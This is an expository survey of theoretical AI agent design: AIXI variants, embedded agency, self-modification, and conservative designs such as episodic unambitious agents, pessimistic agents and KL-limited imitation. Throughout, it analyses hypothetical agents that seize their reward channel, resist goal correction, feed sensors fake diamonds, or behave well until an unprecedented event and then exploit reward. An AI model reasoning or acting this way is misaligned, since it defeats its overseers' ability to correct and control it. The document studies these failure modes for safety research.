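Wyeth and Hutter show that the best achievable value is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and itself lower semicomputable, and if the agent assumes the worst about histories that its hypotheses leave unfinished.

The sign of the utility matters because the computer keeps finding programs, and each new one adds probability to some history. If no history has negative utility, this can only raise the guaranteed minimum. If some histories have negative utility, finding another program that leads to one of them can lower the estimate.

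The utility function doesn't have to be computable. Suppose an agent writes programs, and each program it completes at step $t$ adds $2^{-t}$ to its utility if the program ever halts. No algorithm can calculate the utility of every history, but running the programs gives a lower bound that rises toward the true value. If programs that never halt added these amounts instead, running them would not give such a bound, because a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow.

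For ordinary rewards, treating a stop as death gives the same guarantee if the rewards are non-negative and include 0. If the designer reverses the signs, so that 0 is the best reward and all others are penalties, the agent can approximate its value from above but typically not from below. The designer can fix this by adding a constant to every utility, but only under the worst-case reading, where the constant doesn't affect the agent's choices.

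Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result doesn't directly make near-optimal AIXI easier to compute, since limit-computable values were already enough. Updating on evidence also often destroys the property, but the agent can work around this by comparing values before rescaling them. The result mainly benefits agents that rely on proofs about their own value.

### AIXItl and provable value

Hutter designed such an agent, AIXItl, as a computable version of AIXI. It searches through policies instead of environments. The candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ computing steps per cycle. Each proposes an action and claims a value, meaning the reward it expects to collect under AIXI's prior. AIXItl works as follows:

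1. Before its first action, it checks every string of a fixed length $l_P$ and keeps those that prove of some program that it never claims more than its true value.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs. If one takes longer than $t$ steps, AIXItl stops it, sets its claim to 0 and gives it an arbitrary action.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

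AIXItl needs the proofs because it would otherwise always select a program that claimed the maximum value. With this requirement, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof.

The agent must run about $2^l$ programs per cycle, which is about a million for $l=20$ and $10^{30}$ for $l=100$. At $l=100$, a computer that could run a billion billion programs per second would take some 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking the proofs takes time proportional to $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$, or about $10^{307}$ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits. The proofs are checked only once, but this typically takes far longer than everything else, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

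AIXItl keeps AIXI's goal in that every claim is a lower bound on the quantity AIXI maximises, but it chooses the plan with the highest justified claim, which may not be the best plan. Suppose one plan is worth 0.9 but no program within the time and length limits can justify a claim above 0.3, while another is worth 0.5 and has a justified claim of 0.45. AIXItl chooses the second plan. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program can work out a good action entirely separately from justifying it, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into a good estimate in reasonable time.

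Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, "in some sense", as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. Wyeth and Hutter's result is relevant because a lower semicomputable value can help to prove this convergence, depending on the strength of AIXItl's proof system. If a program can't approach the value from below, claims that don't overstate the value may stay far below it.

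Step 3 also depends on how the designer expresses the goal. A claim of 0 is safe when rewards are never negative. But if every available plan has a negative value, 0 is higher than any claim that doesn't overstate a plan's value, so the agent takes the arbitrary action of a program that ran out of time. A designer who uses penalties would have to replace the 0 with the lowest possible value.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) restricts the hypotheses instead. If every hypothesis is a computation that is certain to finish, the values of the agent's actions are computable. The reward and the planning rule stay the same, but the agent can no longer consider worlds outside the restricted class.

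### Sampling futures and predicting returns

In 2011, Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which ran on ordinary computers and learned small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. It replaces arbitrary programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and it plans by sampling possible futures rather than doing a full search. Leike and Hutter count it among the impressive applications inspired by AIXI, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

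This approximation works with a reward signal if recent percepts are enough to predict it. If the trees reach back only a week, the agent can't learn that its reward depends on which route it took 30 nights ago. Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. If a plan has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the workshop, 1,000 independent samples will miss it about nine times out of ten. The approximation doesn't work at all with a utility function that counts diamonds inside the agent's programs, because the trees model only percepts.

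*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces a newer agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts its return, the discounted total of the rewards that follow an action. At regular intervals it inserts the returns it received into its history, rounded to a fixed number of levels. It learns from this record with a Bayesian mixture of return predictors, much as AIXI learns from a mixture of environments. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally takes a random one.

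The main theorem is that AIQI eventually gets within ε of the best value it could still achieve and stays there. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.95 per step and ε = 0.1, the proof has the agent count rewards over 149 steps, round returns to 2,000 levels and take a random action once in 2,000 steps. Each predictor receives a new true return every 226 steps.

The theorem also assumes that the mixture includes the correct predictor of the agent's returns. That predictor depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on the mixture. The known way to satisfy this assumption uses a special oracle, so AIQI is also an idealised agent. Its designers have, however, run experiments with a computable approximation.

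AIQI, like AIXI, can be given a goal in the form of reward, and it has the same incentive to tamper with that reward. Suppose the agent can always seize its reward channel and collect 1 per step, while honest work yields 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the theorem implies that, under its assumptions, AIQI will eventually exploit the channel, though possibly later than AIXI would, because AIQI doesn't reason about how the channel works. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, some of which may be irreversible.

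AIQI can fail to pursue its goal when it learns from someone else's behaviour, because it may learn how valuable each action was for the person who took it. After studying a clumsy jeweller who ruins most large stones, it may assign a low value to cutting them, even if it would cut them well itself. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a record if any policy can. AIQI also cannot be given a goal about the outside world, because it represents only histories and returns.

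### Does undecidability make alignment impossible?

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from the halting problem, arguing that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI systems is mathematically impossible. They propose letting agents with different aims keep one another in check. In ten debates on ethical topics, totalling 1,029 comments, they found that contrarian agents changed the opinions of open language models more often than a human provocateur changed those of proprietary ones. This is evidence about how language models argue and does not bear on the mathematical claim.

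That claim can mean that no general test for alignment exists, that no safe design exists, or that nobody can state the right goal. Undecidability implies only that no general test exists.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test can correctly determine, for every AI program, whether it is aligned. The argument assumes a judge, a program that decides whether an AI system's output is acceptable for a given input. Suppose a verifier could tell, for every AI program, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and produces only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". Either verdict is wrong, so no such verifier can exist. Rice's theorem gives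 the same result.

However, a designer only needs to assess the program they intend to run, not every program. For instance, a loop that counts to ten clearly halts. Melo and colleagues point out that designers can start with components they have proved acceptable and combine them in ways that preserve the proof, which yields infinitely many provably aligned systems.

In a simpler construction, the system computes an output and the judge checks it before it takes effect. If the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a default output that the judge is known to accept. This works whenever the system and the judge both always finish computing. It avoids testing every input in advance, which would take about a million checks for 20-bit inputs and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000-bit inputs.

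The judge can't assess an output that never arrives, so Melo and colleagues want AI systems to be certain to halt. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but an agent that runs a language model in a loop may not. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. They also suggest giving the agent the utility

$$U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, because it gives the agent a reason to stop without ensuring that it does. One version has an exponentially growing cost, which gives a history that never ends no finite utility and so violates the conditions for an AIXI-like agent.

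Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, and that checking it may take far too long. Every real computer can be checked in principle, because its memory is finite. But one megabit of memory has about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation that checking requires, not undecidability.

AIXItl shows how a design can avoid an undecidable question. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever overstates its value, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they don't. This rule excludes many programs that never overstate their value but lack a proof, including some good policies.

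Undecidability also does not show that a goal is impossible to state. The proof about testing assumes a goal already specified by a judge, and it holds even if the judge is perfect. Writing the judge is hard for other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding diamonds in a model of the world or separating people's wishes from their mistakes. The guarantee is also less useful if the judge is flawed. If the judge approves any output that leads to a picture of a diamond, the designer can prove that the system is aligned with the judge and still get only pictures.

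## Placing the agent inside its environment

Any computer running an approximation of AIXI would be in the same world as the diamonds, but AIXI's equation doesn't include that computer. In the equation, the agent and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such a player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, an embedded agent. Like every real machine, Emmy is part of the world she acts on, and she has to worry about threats from within as well as from outside.

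### What AIXI cannot represent

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) imagines a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions without ever predicting them.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for staying outside a radioactive room. Inside, gripping a piece of waste earns 1 and dropping it earns 0, but radiation turns half of the robot's grips into drops, so going in is worth 0.5. AIXI's planning rule assumes that the agent will take the best action available at the next step, so AIXI values going in at 1. Experience doesn't correct this, because the history lists each drop as an action the agent took, and every visit confirms that gripping earns 1 and dropping earns 0.

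Nate Soares gave an earlier example, a box of prizes that destroys itself if it senses heat from an agent thinking too hard. Wyeth objects that an approximation of AIXI could learn this like any other regularity, given some experience of similar situations. The hot room is a harder case because the radiation corrupts the agent's choice itself.

Hardened AIXI, a patch Wyeth devised with Hutter, ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what the agent would have chosen at each step. The robot then finds that it chose to grip and that the waste fell half the time, which looks like an ordinary fact about the room. It therefore values going in at 0.5 and stays out.

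AIXI also can't represent an edit to its goal. Suppose a technician is coming to replace its sum of rewards with something else. AIXI can predict the visit and what it will observe afterwards, but it works out all its later actions by maximising the current sum. It therefore expects to keep pursuing that sum, so the change of goal gives it no reason to resist or help the technician.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

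None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains an exact copy of AIXI, or one that computes AIXI itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses. A learning problem is realisable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Solomonoff's error bound and Hutter's proof that AIXI's forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes both assume realisability, so neither applies in a world with a second AIXI.

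Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the longer list has a different optimal agent, which may not be on it either. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. The problem is to find a class of strategies that is broad enough to be interesting and also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from the class.

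Narrow classes are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and then defect for ever. The best reply is to do the same with a suitably chosen round, so it belongs to the same class of strategies. But a player with these beliefs could never understand an opponent who forgives. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress towards richer classes was slow and that several impossibility results hindered it.

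### Agents whose code can change

Some researchers kept AIXI's way of planning but allowed the planner to be changed. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code and introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into something that can only repeat a default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximiser accepts because nothing else offers as much reward, but if it has misread the situation, it can no longer correct the mistake. For example, an agent that otherwise expects a total reward of 500 will accept an offer of 1,000 that it thinks is 60% likely to be genuine. If the offer turns out to be false, the agent is left as a simpleton with little or no reward.

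In their work on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward maximiser with a delusion box, whose code can only be the original or the simpleton's. The box gives a reward of 1 as long as the original code runs, so the agent only has to keep that code running. If it knows its environment, it behaves exactly like the survival agent.

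The goal seeker faces a harder problem, because the box hides threats from it. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to find safety first, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating whatever might harm it. The knowledge seeker still avoids the box, but the risk of death makes it more timid.

### Three ways to judge a changed self

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will protect their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function $u_{t+1}$ the agent will use at the next step, and with it the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$.

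A realistic agent values an action $a$ after history $h$ at

$$Q_t(ha)=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\,u_t(hae)+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(hae)\,\bigr],$$

where $e$ is the next percept and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It judges the whole future by its present utility function $u_t$, but expects the new policy to choose the later actions. Changing either feature gives a different agent.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act | Attitude to rewriting its goal |
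|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a diamond-making agent gets a utility of 0.8 per step and discounts by 0.9, so that continuing to make diamonds is worth $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$. It can replace its utility function with one that gives every history a score of 1. It would then have no reason to make diamonds, and we assume it would make none.

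- The hedonistic agent scores the future with the new function. The change is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so it makes the change.
- The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on making diamonds. The change is worth 8, the same as no change, so it may rewrite itself by accident.
- The realistic agent counts 0.8 for the current step and nothing afterwards. The change is worth 0.8 against 8, so it declines.

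Standard AIXI is closest to the ignorant agent, since designs that separate the agent from its world usually plan this way.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the agent only ever changes into versions that also act optimally by its original utility function. Suppose the current version is optimal and considers a successor that would act worse after some percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so choosing that successor has lower expected value than keeping the current policy, and the agent rejects it. The successor it does choose therefore acts optimally after every percept, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

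Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, so it may make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification that might also rule out useful changes.

### What goal preservation leaves open

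The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it, though Everitt and colleagues would like the agent to learn this instead. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function or policy. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its goal as "return 1", but it may still alter the chess program to report wins. An agent whose original goal was to receive a certain signal will preserve that goal.

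Protecting a goal is harmful when the goal is wrong, because the agent resists correction. If the designer implements value learning by updating the utility function itself, the agent has an incentive to stop the updates. It may also remove any exploration the designer added, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

The guarantee also depends on perfect planning. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it no longer holds when the agent's rationality is bounded. Discounting may explain why. Suppose the diamond maker accepts any plan within 0.01 of the best. With a discount of 0.9, a loss that begins $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $0.9^t$, so the agent may accept a successor that is worse by $0.01/0.9^t$ when it takes over. That is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it exceeds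 10, the most that any future can be worth, so the successor may achieve nothing. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would reconsider at every step and stay within 0.01 of the best each time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent can reason incorrectly and put off an important task for ever, roughly because each version trusts a later one to do it.

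### Letting the environment compute the agent

In all these models, something outside the world still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this assumption in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can change both, but leave the computation to an external device. Even this first stage rules out a universally good agent, because for any agent there is an environment that recognises it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

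They then let the environment do the computing as well. The agent is now just a pattern of bits that develops according to the laws of its world, and the designer chooses only the initial pattern $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits. The best choice maximises

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ is the designer's model of the universe, $\pi_t$ is the state at step $t$ of the part of the universe that the utility function examines, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on that step. AIXI's planning rule maximises at every step, but here the only maximisation is over $\pi_1$. Everything the agent later does follows from $\rho$.

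Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in Conway's Game of Life. The agent's utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect and avoid them. The utility could also be the number of live cells in the whole grid.

A designer can therefore state a goal about the world without using the agent's percepts. The utility function belongs to the designer and need not appear in the agent. To state a goal about diamonds, however, the designer has to recognise diamonds in the states that $\rho$ describes, and if $\rho$ is a mixture of arbitrary programs, this is the ontology problem again. Orseau and Ring define the best $\pi_1$ but give no method for finding it. They say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter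 think that the model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

### Predicting one's own actions

A smaller change to AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the entire history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It forecasts each percept by conditioning on the history and the action it is considering, so its own action becomes evidence about which program runs the world.

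This can change which actions a goal leads to. Suppose two programs are equally likely. In one, the agent has sound hardware, works 90% of the time and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the other, the agent has faulty hardware, works 10% of the time and always gets 0. AIXI values working and resting at 0.5 each, because neither affects the hardware. Joint AIXI treats working as a sign of sound hardware, so it values working at 0.9 and resting at 0.1. It chooses to work because working is evidence of a higher reward, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory.

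Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. If the program for this rule is 10 bits long, standard AIXI gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least $2^{-10}$, however long the history. Its forecasts must therefore approach certainty, since otherwise this total would fall to 0. For joint AIXI, however, they prove that the total does fall to 0 for some sequences of actions.

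Wyeth and Hutter show that with Solomonoff's normalisation, the agent learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops, so here it learns that the percept will copy the action. The probability missing from the original forecasts therefore belongs to histories that break off. If we read a break as death, the agent repeatedly expects a substantial chance of dying, even though its environment only ever returns its action.

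The damaging action sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never choose one, so nobody knows whether it fails in practice. Whether normalisation works in random environments is also unknown. A designer can still give joint AIXI a reward or a utility function on histories, but has no general guarantee that it will learn which actions serve that goal.

### Reflective oracles, step by step

Joint AIXI has problems because its hypotheses do not include the process that produces its actions. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, allow the hypotheses to include that process. Like a halting oracle, a reflective oracle answers questions that no program can answer, but it also has to answer questions about programs that consult it.

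1. A question consists of a program, which may use random bits and the oracle itself, and a number $p$. It asks whether the program prints 1 with probability greater than $p$.
2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.
3. Consider a program that asks whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always print 1. Both answers are wrong.
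4. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half. That is the one case in which a random answer is allowed, so the contradiction disappears.
5. A fixed-point theorem shows that some set of answers is consistent for all such programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B, whose values $v_A$ and $v_B$ lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that simulates the future and prints 1 with probability $(1+v_A-v_B)/2$, then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. It takes A if the answer is yes and B otherwise. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal, so the agent never has to detect a tie. The agent is now itself a program that uses the oracle, so if its hypotheses include all such programs, they include worlds that contain the agent and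 its copies.

Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to solve the grain of truth problem for a class that contains every computable strategy. They prove that Bayesian players in a known, endlessly repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the game either, they can still reach an approximate equilibrium by Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate these strategies.

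The designer can still express the goal through rewards, but must also consider which oracle the agents use. Suppose two agents carry a diamond together. If both go left they earn 1, if both go right they earn 0.2, and if they separate they earn nothing. An oracle that leads both to go right is consistent, because each does best by going right if the other does. Like the choice of reference machine, the choice of oracle can change how agents with the same goal behave.

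Wyeth combines the oracle with joint prediction to get an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones. In the hot room, this agent can learn that half of its grips will become drops, so it values going in at 0.5 and stays outside without a patch.

But an agent that predicts its own actions may not trust itself to act well. In an example that Wyeth credits to a colleague, an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Reaching it is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0, so the agent jumps in only if it is more than 50% sure that it will then choose to swim. Otherwise it never jumps, and so never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes such an agent nearly optimal, but has since marked the proof as broken.

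### Agents that reason about their copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, builds a general theory on joint prediction, in which agents have beliefs about "universes" that each describe the agent's behaviour and everything around it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's own behaviour is therefore always informative about its environment, which may contain other agents.

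This changes how copies treat each other. Suppose two copies play a single prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)$. Cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. A conventional agent, which treats its copy's choice as fixed, defects whatever $p$ is.

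Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. They use reflective oracles to construct universal agents whose hypotheses include the true universe.

The theory doesn't determine which goal the designer should choose. The agents still receive rewards as percepts, and the results concern how well they pursue those rewards by their own judgement. The designer also may not want copies to cooperate. If two copies inspect each other's diamonds, each might accept glass from the other, reasoning that this makes it more likely that the other is doing the same.

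### When the input channel is one more object

Rewards and utility functions on histories both require the agent to have a definite input. AIXI has one by definition, since its 500th percept is whatever the environment sends at step 500. For an embedded agent, a percept is a pattern of charge in a memory chip connected to a camera, so "what the agent observes" is undefined until somebody specifies which physical events count.

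Suppose the goal is to observe as many diamonds as possible. If the designer counts whatever arrives at the original chip, an agent that protects its goal will guard that chip and feed it pictures of diamonds, and will gain nothing from a better camera connected to a new chip. If the designer counts whatever any running copy of the program receives, the agent can score by starting more copies in front of a screen showing diamonds. The designer also has to specify what the rest of the history is worth if someone destroys the chip. Orseau and Ring raise the underlying questions of which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies and what it means for the agent to die. In their Game of Life example, the agent can drift away from the cells where it started.

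Everitt and colleagues' distinction between changing the goal and changing the percepts also becomes hard to draw. The utility function and the latest camera image may sit in neighbouring memory cells, and an agent can overwrite either with the same kind of action. If the function refers only to the image, the agent's reason to leave the function alone doesn't extend to the image.

To repair the goal, the designer would have to locate the camera, the cable and the chip in the agent's model of the world, and state which changes to them are legitimate. This is the same ontology identification problem that arises when the goal is about diamonds. A designer who can solve it for the sensor may also be able to solve it for diamonds, and would then not need to define the goal in terms of the sensor. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines goals in terms of computations instead of inputs, so it avoids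 the sensor altogether.

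## Limiting the agent when the goal may be wrong

None of the ways to give an agent a goal guarantees that the goal is right, so a designer can limit what the agent will do to pursue it. The limit has to work without a list of forbidden outcomes, because a designer who could write a complete list could put it into the goal. Michael Cohen, whose argument about reward tampering came up earlier, has worked with several colleagues on designs of this kind that keep reward as the goal and change how the agent pursues it.

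### Rewards that end with the episode

AIXI gains from taking over its reward channel because doing so increases its reward for the rest of its life. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that lives in episodes and maximises only the current episode's reward. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

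The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves, by which time the agent has received every reward it cares about. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and after 40 of them an agent earning 0.6 per step finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and seize a bank on its behalf. The agent would lose 60 × 0.6 = 36 in reward and gain nothing. Waiting until the last step would avoid the loss, but the agent would still gain nothing, so it is indifferent to power outside the room, though not opposed to it.

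This argument concerns which actions actually produce reward, but the agent acts on its beliefs about that. It may suspect that its reward is the number a memory cell ends up holding, which somebody could still change after the door opens. The designers therefore also need a prior that leads the agent to drop such hypotheses, and they prove only that it eventually will.

The drawback is that the operator has to judge the work from inside the room. An agent asked for a way to make diamonds is rewarded for a convincing design, whether or not the design works. The paper treats this failure as recoverable, since a better-informed team can return and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. It also considers blackmail, and argues that an operator can defeat a threat of outside harm by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the agent has no reason to avoid designing a furnace that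 explodes next year, because the explosion wouldn't reduce this episode's reward.

### Acting on the worst plausible forecast

The pessimistic agent of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* can work in the open and plan far ahead. It has a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose actions for it. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
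2. It values each policy at the lowest expected reward that any of these hypotheses gives it, and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn. If this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the worst-case value is 0.

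Suppose four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The workshop's usual method is worth 0.6 under all of them. A new furnace is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second, and 0 under the other two, which predict an explosion. On average the furnace is worth 0.79, so AIXI would use it. With β = 0.95 the pessimist keeps three hypotheses, values the furnace at 0 and stays with the usual method. With β = 0.85 it keeps only two, values the furnace at 0.8 and uses it.

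The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, perhaps a fire in the workshop, and let μ be the true environment. Suppose a hypothesis $\mu_E$ matches μ until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Until there is a fire, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ and gives any action that starts a fire a worst-case value of 0. It then takes another action or defers to the mentor.

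This is the sweeper's dogma again, but here the designer uses the fear deliberately, and the mentor can help the agent overcome groundless fears.

The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before it has happened is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial weight on the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to it. If describing $E$ adds ten bits to a program, $c_E$ is about 1/1,000. With $w(\mu)=1/2$, a 99% guarantee then needs β to be about 0.999995. An untrained agent might give the true environment a weight of only $2^{-1000}$, which would make the required β absurdly close to 1. The remedy is to let the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with much better beliefs.

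The designer doesn't have to describe $E$, or even recognise it when it happens. But the agent's hypotheses must include both the true environment and the version that punishes $E$, so they must be allowed enough computing time to check for $E$. The real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. The theorem doesn't restrict the mentor, who could still start a fire, for example.

In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could use any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and that people overlook many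 of these. They don't say how quickly the agent catches up with its mentor, and the general version takes far too much computation to run.

### Staying close to a human policy

Another way to limit an agent is to let it maximise reward only among policies that resemble one people trust. Developers of language models do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single choice, the divergence of the agent's policy π from a base policy $b$ is

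$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

The designer sets a limit on the number of bits the agent can use over its whole life. Raising an action's probability from 1 in 1,000 under the base policy to certainty uses about 10 bits, and giving any probability to an action that the base policy never takes uses infinitely many.

If the base policy were the trusted person's own, the agent could never do anything that person would never do. In practice the designer has only a model that predicts the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain red button, but the available evidence doesn't rule it out, so the model gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The model is still good, since the person's behaviour diverges from it by only 0.015 bits. But an agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the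 person.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that more data helps very little when the model is an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. Suppose the model imitates a person in a workshop where it has never snowed. One hypothesis is that the person will go on behaving as before. Another is that the person will do so until it first snows, and then do whatever brings the agent the most reward. Both fit the records perfectly. If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, it keeps $2^{-30}$ of the first one's weight, however long the records are.

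The agent can therefore behave perfectly until it snows and then seize its reward channel. The switch uses about 30 bits, once. Averaged over a lifetime of a million steps, that is 0.00003 bits per step, so even a per-step limit that would look very strict could allow it.

In general, after any unprecedented event $E$, some policy achieves a value above any chosen level $v$ below the maximum, with a divergence from the imitator of at most about

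$$K(U)+K(E)+K(s)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for its argument, $U$ is the utility function, and $d$ is the fixed cost of a planning routine. The number $s$ is $v$ times the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. Writing down $s$ could take many bits, so the bound is strongest when some suitable $v$ makes $s$ simple. Neither the person's character nor the amount of data appears in the formula.

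More data raises the safe budget only because simple events tend to happen early, which leaves more complicated ones for later. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe budget hardly rises. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. When they trained a language model with a fixed budget, it used much of that budget early on to switch to a simple and unhelpful behaviour.

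Measuring closeness by total variation distance can be worse. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person, a limit of 1% lets the agent act 1% of the time in ways the person never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed goal.

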